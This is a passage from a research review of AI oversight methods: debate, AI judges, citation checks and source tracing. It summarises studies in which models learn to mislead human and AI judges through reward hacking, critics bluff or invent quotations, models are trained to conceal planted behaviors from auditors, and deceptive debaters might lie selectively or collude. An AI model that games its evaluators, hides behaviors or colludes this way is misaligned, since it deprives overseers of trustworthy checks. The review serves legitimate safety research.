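Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 when Alice claims the support of two-thirds of the papers. If each chosen claim is itself broken down, and this happens d times, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least

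1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this chance is 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 debates, each ending with one human judgment, would give a 95% chance of exposing the error. Checking every endpoint would take 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, judgments.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but knows nothing else about. Debate therefore remains resource-intensive for fragile arguments. If a conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps of an argument, ρ is 1,000. Excluding fragile arguments seems reasonable for claims based on many pieces of evidence, but some important claims are fragile by nature. For example, one wrong line can make a program insecure, however good the rest of the code is.

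### How much does the judge have to read?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s logic gates, the judge needs at most

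log₂ s + 3

bits. With 1,048,576 gates, that is 23 bits: 20 to read which gate Bob chose, and three for the gate's output and its two inputs.

They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. They give a figure of around 20 for an input of a million bits. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit, but some problems could require several times as many.

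These results assume unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step. They show that debate could save the judge a great deal of time, but they do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would be as efficient.

### When the judge is wrong

A debate that ends in a simple question helps only if the judge answers that question correctly. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, when nobody knows which. It proposes letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that still holds despite that many errors.

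Debaters influence which questions the judge sees. If the manager would misread 1% of the 1,048,576 patient records, she would get about 10,000 wrong. Debaters trained to win might learn to steer toward those records, so she could be wrong in far more than 1% of debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, which found that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The analysis suggests that a jury of different kinds of judges might reduce this risk, although it would not if its members shared a mistake.

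Judges can also respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and choose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: placing favorable information early, adding length, using jargon or committing a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a statistically significant effect.

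The experiment may overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged from the version without the trick, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon.

### Do debates help people?

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people in five experiments. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects. One pair was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One statement was that the government banned them, and the other was that it funded early research and then lost interest. People chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one of the statements.

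People's accuracy on a question rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate about it (p = .028). After consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, although people became more confident. When people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this change was not statistically significant either.

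The main result is weaker than it looks. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, so this comparison uses only some of the 507 judgments. Guessing between two options would score 50% on average, and 92 people guessing would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

The debate group also started out less accurate than the consultancy group on the specific questions, even though Carro and colleagues balanced each condition so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject. If everyone in the debate group had replaced their first answer with a coin flip, average accuracy would have risen to 50%, an increase more than half as large as the observed gain. Coin flips would have slightly lowered the consultancy group's accuracy. After the discussions, the two groups were 8.9 points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with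 groups this small.

Debate may still have helped, since more people corrected a wrong answer than abandoned a right one. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, people who reported at least 85% confidence after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. But only 28% of the judgments were made with that much confidence.

When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This reanalysis used the same data, so it does not independently confirm the main result. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it brought no further improvement.

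Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people often already hold firm views. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy in that study too, but people's accuracy improved less than in their own newer experiment. Participants in the newer experiment started from a lower score, which left more room to improve.

Testing oversight on unfamiliar topics limits how much people's own knowledge can affect the results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed earlier experiments on simple oversight methods and concluded that such knowledge probably contributed to the good results. The people knew things that the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

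### Do debates help AI judges?

Carro and colleagues gave the same task to AI models. The table shows results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large change.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
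| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The model also did worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041), so reading persuasive text may have led it to abandon correct answers whether or not anyone argued back. The gain for GPT-5.2 is also somewhat uncertain, because the roughly 200 debates the judges saw were 100 debates, each shown with the arguments in two different orders, which provide less evidence than 200 separate debates.

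Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from training, so the experiment mainly tested whether a debate would make them abandon what they knew. An overseer usually wants to know whether debate can help a judge who doesn't know the answer. To create less knowledgeable judges, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate corrected few of them. Accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that kept the false belief may have done so only because they were instructed to hold it.

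Panels of AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. When the panel used different models, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. These panels also gave their judges different personas, so either change could explain the difference.

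In an older study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly, unless the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. They then examined 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Current models reason much better, so they may make fewer such errors.

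More rounds of argument might help a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker. But Elasky and colleagues had found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

### Why a debater told to lie is an imperfect test

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned one debater the false answer. This lets them measure how often the judge picks the correct answer, but a system with its own reasons to mislead would differ from an assigned debater in several ways.

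A model assigned to argue for a false answer may not do it well. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to stick to a consistent line of argument because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward agreement. Some of the same researchers reported in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. A system trained or motivated to deceive might therefore win more often than these debaters did.

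A deceptive system could also choose when to lie. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, neither system has to defend a false answer, and both can give the same answer. A deceptive system could answer 995 questions out of 1,000 honestly and mislead the judge only on the five where it expected to succeed. The judge would be right 99.5% of the time, but the five errors might be on the questions that mattered most. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average performance, not the worst case.

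In another respect, the test is too hard, because every debate in these experiments includes a debater assigned to lie, while an ordinary AI system may seldom have any reason to deceive. So the manager cannot learn from the error rates how often a debate about her report would mislead her.

Finally, the theory assumes that each debater tries to win. Two copies of a deceptive system might share a goal that matters more to them than winning, in which case neither would expose the other. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "exploration guarantees" among the other requirements for debate to work, meaning some assurance that debaters will try the strategies that should be rewarded during training. Training cannot reward a debater for exposing a lie if the debater never does so. Two such systems could argue at length about whether the fall in admissions was 31% or 29% and never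 mention the missing comparison group.

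## What happens when a model is trained to pass the check or to hide something?

In most of the debate experiments above, the judge only gave verdicts. If developers also use a judge's verdicts as a training reward, a check that works well on ordinary outputs can fail.

Suppose an automatic checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported claims in hospital reports. A hospital manager could tolerate that error rate if the system writing the reports had never been trained against the checker. During training, the system might write 20 different unsupported versions of a claim. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Training then makes claims like the accepted ones more common. After many rounds, the checker may accept most of the system's unsupported claims instead of 5%.

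This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score from the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It doesn't require any intention to deceive.

### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

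The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

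Thirty-five paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage available. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
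| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. After training, they defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

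Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs may explain much of this result. In the reading task, the training software cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, and the reward models were not given the passage. As a result, the model being trained often could not determine the right answer, and the reward could not favor it.

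When the critics supplied the full passages and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. Cutting the passages again lowered accuracy but did not bring back the reward hacking, so the change of model or prompt must also have mattered. The critics repeated only one of the three training setups and none of the tests with people. The original researchers replied that withholding the passage simulates a judge who has no time to read it. The original experiment is better evidence that a model trained on a poor reward can mislead people than that ordinary RLHF usually does.

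### Using a debate as the reward

Early attempts to train AI debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to report such a gain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 study by Google DeepMind, examined whether a critic can keep a judge reliable while a model trains against that judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward.

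The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems with known answers. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The study compared three kinds of reward:

- With the judge alone, the judge reads the model's solution and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes are favorable, the reward is 0.75.
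- In a debate, the same model also plays a critic, which comments on the solution before the judge votes. The critic receives 1 minus the solver's reward, or 0.25 in this case, and training improves the model in both roles.
- With true answers, an answer key replaces the judge. This shows roughly what training could achieve with a perfect check of the final answer.

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's answers contained remarks made to look like the judge's or the critic's. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

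The researchers measured the judge's reliability using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

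Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts all 70 plus 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.85 and the MCC is 0.64. If the model learns to get 27 of the 30 wrong answers accepted, the average reward rises to 0.97 even though the model is no better at mathematics, and the MCC falls to 0.27.

With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the judge alone. Training on true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

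(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between the weak judge and the answer key. This percentage is uncertain because it divides one small difference by another. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share would be about 23%. The figure for true answers also comes from a single training run.

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

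Reward hacking also carried over to new problems. Models trained against the judge earned almost as much reward on new problems as on their training problems, while the model trained on true answers had a much larger gap. The researchers suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some questions.

### Critics that exploit the judge

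A critic trained to win can learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favored long responses. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but their reward came only from votes against the solver. Training therefore overrode the instructions, and by the end these critics rarely conceded that a solution was correct. A critic like that would object to the hospital report whether or not it had a flaw.

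When the researchers weakened the judge, critics often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

Wells and colleagues (2026) found worse exploitation in a similar experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter judge. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, the critic would first approve a solution, then condemn it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that the solver in that experiment could already answer most of the problems, and that the researchers had limited how long it could reason.

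A solver's answers can therefore improve without the critic's verdicts improving. A developer who wanted only a better solver might tolerate such a critic, but a manager who relied on its verdicts would reject good reports.

It is also unclear how much training the critic matters. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by selecting the best of many responses, and found that optimizing the critic this way added little.

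### Rewarding models for their citations

Developers have also used citation checks as training rewards since WebGPT. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a typical design in which software checks that each cited source is among those the system retrieved, and an AI judge scores relevance and support. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also requires the supported claims to connect in a chain that leads to the final answer.

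Training may reward format as well as content. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives content a weight of 0.6 and format a weight of 0.4, so a report could still score 0.4 out of 1 if its citations are perfectly formatted but support none of its claims.

Rewarding a model for its citations can make them support its answers better. *MCite-RL* (2026) trained a system that answers from visual material. When training rewarded only the answers, citation precision rose slightly and soon leveled off. Khan and Bhuyan had likewise found no clear gain in faithfulness from rewarding answers alone. In *MCite-RL*, adding a citation reward improved results further, including on kinds of data absent from the training set. This shows that the citations matched the evidence better, but not that the cited material produced the answers.

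Better citations do not always come with better answers. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that Front, a system trained with reinforcement learning, had the best average citation scores of the existing methods it compared, but gave worse answers than another system on one dataset.

The choice of judge can also affect what a model learns. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI judges on 624 citations, many of them deliberately misleading. Judges with similar overall scores made different kinds of errors. Suppose two judges each misjudge 10 of 100 citations, one by accepting bad citations and the other by rejecting good ones. Training on the first judge's verdicts could teach a model to make unsupported claims, while training on the second's could teach it to avoid legitimate sources. The study did not train models on the judges' verdicts.

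Faithfulness is harder to reward because the reward must depend on which source produced the claim. *SelfCite* (2025) comes closer to this by basing its reward on removal tests, although these tests can mislead when two passages contain the same fact. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a model for finding the paper that a passage's author originally cited. The model must choose a paper it has retrieved, which rules out invented references, but the author's choice is only a proxy for the right source.

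A reward for answers that merely look well sourced might encourage fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for base models, which had learned only to predict text, and 56.7% for versions trained further as assistants. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the assistants but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

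Naboulsi also built a scoring model that used only surface features of citations. It scored the assistants' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it gave higher scores for more citations. But the experiment did not vary the reward during training, and a model better at following instructions would also produce more citations on request. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven."

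### Deception on instruction

All of these results can occur even if the model does not intend to deceive. Researchers can most easily test deceptive systems by instructing a model to mislead, as they did with the debaters assigned false answers and the manipulative assistants that the wardens watched.

The DeepMind researchers also instructed their solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction. Training then raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, both with and without a critic, probably because it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training corrected deliberately poor debaters more slowly when the judge was weaker or, in a second experiment, when debates were longer.

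### Models trained to hide a behavior

In *AUDITBENCH*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring one country's interests. For each behavior, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the copies not to admit the behavior, using either examples of evasive answers or a stronger method that also penalized admitting it. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behavior and the two training methods.

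An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

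Most of this gain came from the models trained on documents, where the tool's success rate was 83–87%. The gain largely disappeared on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment method. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models, and nine of the twelve did worse. Tools that examined the models' internal signals also helped on some of the easier models and reduced success on the harder ones.

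Some tools produced false leads. One tool that pushed models toward honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that arise more gradually.

One planted behavior was inventing citations when a user asked for sources on AI safety. None of the tools looked up a source, although checking whether a source exists would be an obvious way to expose an invented one.

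One tool did give evidence of where a behavior came from, by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. What the model writes there tends to resemble the conversations in its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. But when it wrote the user's messages, the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the copies with the weaker concealment training.

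### Deception that nobody planted

Deception that a model develops on its own is the hardest kind to test, because researchers first have to find it. DeepMind's solver misled its judge without being told to, and so did Wen and colleagues' models. But neither study shows that the models intended to create a false belief.

Methods that detect planted deception may not work on misleading behavior that arises in training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal signals. It recognized faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. One possible reason is that their model had no internal signal that its programs were wrong, so the detector had nothing to find.

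Apparently no one has published a test of a citation check against a model trained to defeat it, or against one that deceives without being trained to. We therefore don't know how often a reviewer would notice that such a model had cited only the genuine studies that supported its conclusion. The studies that traced planted traits to training data used models that had not learned to hide those traits.

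## Does access to sources improve direct inspection?

A reviewer who can open the study that the hospital report cites, or search the web, can combine inspection with some source tracing. Researchers have tested reviewers with different kinds of access to sources, from the whole web to a few short quotations that someone else chose.

### Leaving the page to judge it

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with PhDs, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites. Everyone could leave the page and search the web, and the researchers reminded them of this before each task.

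In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200–500 members, broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half the historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College. The researchers also scored each person's conclusions about the College's site from 0 (wrong) to 2 (specific and correct). Fact-checkers averaged 2.0, historians 0.7 and students 0.16.

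The fact-checkers left the College's article after about half a minute, usually to find out more about the group behind it. Wineburg and McGrew use the term *lateral reading* for leaving a site to see what others say about it. Most historians relied on the page itself. Seven of the ten commented on its list of references, and several took the journals listed there as a sign that the article was trustworthy.

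Outside information also helped people inspect the text. One fact-checker read about the College elsewhere and then returned to its article, which advised schools not to single out any group in their anti-bullying programs. He now recognized this advice as an objection to programs that protect gay students, and said he would have missed it if he had read only the article.

Another task used a website about the minimum wage whose sponsor called itself a nonprofit research organization. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the sponsor. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, compared with six historians and 40% of the students.

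Being able to search was not enough. One historian looked up the minimum wage site, but every result on the page came from the organization she was investigating. In a third task, to find out who had paid for a lawsuit, another historian spent nearly three minutes reading a court document that didn't include the backer's name.

Everyone in the study had the same access, so it compares habits and cannot show how much access itself helps. The groups were small, and the tasks rewarded finding out who was behind a website or a lawsuit, which lateral reading does best. Lateral reading would be less useful for finding an arithmetic mistake in the hospital report.

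*Lateral reading* (2021) reports that students from middle school to college became better at evaluating online content when teachers taught them fact-checkers' strategies in person, and that college students also learned the strategies in an online course.

### Judging a story through quotations

Other experiments controlled what the judge could read. They used questions about long science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Few people know these stories, so judges have to rely on the text they see.

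In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had writers argue for each answer and pick up to three excerpts to support it. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story.

Participants were right 62.5–70.2% of the time with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts raised this to 72.3–74.0%. Adding the arguments as well did not help, and accuracy was 67.7–71.7%.

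A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), let writers attack each other's arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges could abstain, but when they had little incentive to, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the excerpts alone and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counterarguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

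These judges could search the story themselves, so the debaters had less to reveal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, most from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software highlighted exact quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

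*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. Software compared each quotation with the story, and the researchers told the AI judges to trust only quotations that matched exactly.

| Study and judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | Not tested | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
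| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (earlier study) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study started out almost undecided, so without help they would probably have been right about half the time. Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = .04), and the researchers added the consultancy condition partway through.

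People who read Khan and colleagues' debates scored almost as high as the 89% reported for people with the full text, but that figure comes from an earlier study with a wider set of questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so people with the text would probably have scored higher on them. For AI judges, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between seeing only the question and seeing the whole story.

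### Evidence or argument?

Debate may have helped in these experiments mainly by giving judges evidence they lacked rather than by making them better at scrutinizing an argument. Khan and colleagues tested this by changing what AI debaters could show an AI judge. The judge did best when it saw only quotations, worse when it saw quotations and arguments, and worst when it saw only arguments. Debaters could defend a wrong answer more easily when they could write free text.

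*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found that every AI judge, even the weakest, did better with the article itself than with a debate about it. Its less consistent results when nothing was hidden from the judges point to the same conclusion.

But the amount of evidence cannot explain all of the benefit. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (an average of 5.8% versus 3.5%), yet judges were less accurate after consultancy. A dishonest consultant can quote many genuine passages while avoiding the one that matters. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get a key passage out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that passage, although in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence. Both percentages are rough because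 judges made only about 25 errors in each condition.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, this advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at choosing evidence, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also worse than humans at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

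In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge sees evidence from both sides and each side can answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes *double consultancy*, a way to separate these two effects. Two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's statements, and the judge reads both. If debate does better than double consultancy, the difference comes from the replies.

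Critics also helped some of the judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, who could already see everything, so passing on evidence cannot explain the benefit. Critics can therefore improve how well judges scrutinize what they already see, but less reliably than they can help a judge who is missing the relevant text.

### AI judges with documents and search

Access to the source may improve an AI judge's accuracy more than using a stronger model does. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. A mid-tier model that could read the document scored 11.9 percentage points higher than a frontier model that could not, measured by *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

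Access to the source mainly prevented false alarms. With it, the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly rejected fell from 43% to 15%. On one set of news summaries, the judge found 93% of the errors without the source, but only because it flagged most sentences. The source did not help it find more errors, but it stopped the judge from flagging correct sentences. In some tests with long documents, the judge seemed unable to use the source.

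The size of the advantage is partly due to the task. A judge who has not read a document can only guess whether it supports a claim, based on how plausible the claim sounds. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a source helps a judge decide whether a claim is true.

Web search is a weaker form of access because the judge has to find the right source. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated. Web search brought only moderate improvements, although fact-checks of the claims were available online. Giving the models a collection of PolitiFact's summaries raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%.

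That comparison favors the summaries, since they came from the same organization whose ratings counted as correct. The models could use good evidence once somebody had collected it, but they might not do as well on a new claim that nobody has checked. The manager would face such a claim if her report is about an unfamiliar treatment.

Web search can make a model worse at checking claims. In *CaseFacts* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check claims about US Supreme Court decisions and name the relevant cases. With web search, its combined score fell, mostly because it chose worse cases, while its verdicts became only slightly less accurate. Search sometimes returned cases only loosely related to the claim.

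Some of this loss may come from the scoring. The benchmark accepted only cases from a fixed list of 3,299, so a relevant case from outside the list counted as a mistake, even though a lawyer might have found it useful. Still, the experiment shows that a judge with search has to reject poor results as well as find good ones. The historian who found only the minimum wage group's own pages had the same problem.

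### When a true quotation misleads

An opponent who can quote the same source can expose a genuine quotation that misleads. In one story from Parrish and colleagues' follow-up experiment, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question was about the ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, while the wrong one said that the passengers were going to bounty hunters.

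A writer defending the wrong answer accurately quoted the ship as saying that its masters "will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer then argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, who would want their captives unharmed. Someone who saw only this passage might find this argument reasonable.

The opponent quoted another line, in which the ship says, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." This line gives the masters a different motive, which the judge could see without reading the whole story. The other side replied with a genuine quotation of its own, "like rabbits in a snare," as evidence of a trap. The judge still had to decide which passages answered the question.

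The same thing could happen with the hospital report. Suppose it quotes the cited study's finding that admissions fell by 31% after the treatment began, but omits the next sentence, which reports a 30% fall at hospitals that did not use the treatment. A critic who had only the report could object that it gives no comparison group. With access to the study, the critic could quote the omitted sentence and show the manager that the treatment probably made little difference.

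This works only if the judge considers which quotations the software has verified. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to trust them. The opponent also needs access to the omitted passage and a reason to reveal it. If the comparison with other hospitals appears only in a different study, neither side can quote it from the study they have, so someone would have to search for it.

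## Which approach scales better as AI systems become more capable?

As AI systems become more capable, reviewers may have more outputs to check, fall further behind the systems in ability, and see more new work that has no earlier source. Simple source checks still work well with more outputs and more capable systems, but they cannot confirm a new result. Confirming one requires direct inspection, which scales well mainly where a computer can check every step.

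### What each check costs

Looking up a reference costs little. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared programs that look for fabricated references. Their own program, which applies fixed rules to records from bibliographic databases, costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

The main limit on scaling is the time people spend reviewing what a program flags. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 references are fabricated, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a scientific conference. At the accuracy they measured, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 181 of the 200 but also flag 1,509 genuine references, so only 11% of its flags would be correct. They also tested running the rule-based program first and using Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for the entries the program could not settle. This combination would catch 198 of the 200 and flag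 363 genuine references. That result is probably too favorable, because the researchers developed the program alongside the test.

More searching can create more work. When GPT-5.1 could search databases, it caught 97% of the fabricated references, up from 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Checking whether a source supports a claim usually takes another model call for each claim and source.

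Influence scores take far more computation to set up. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) first computed a gradient for each of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model. It compressed the gradients into about 360 gigabytes and could then score every example against 1,000 outputs in under four minutes. The scores are also rough. In a separate test on a small model, their correlation with the true effects of removing an example and retraining was only 0.40.

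Tracing outputs to the data from the first stage of training would be much harder. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, like FineWeb, would contain 15 billion sequences of 1,000 tokens, about 4,000 times as many examples as in that test. If storage and time grew in proportion, the compressed gradients would fill about 1.4 petabytes, and scoring the 1,000 outputs would take ten days on the same hardware.

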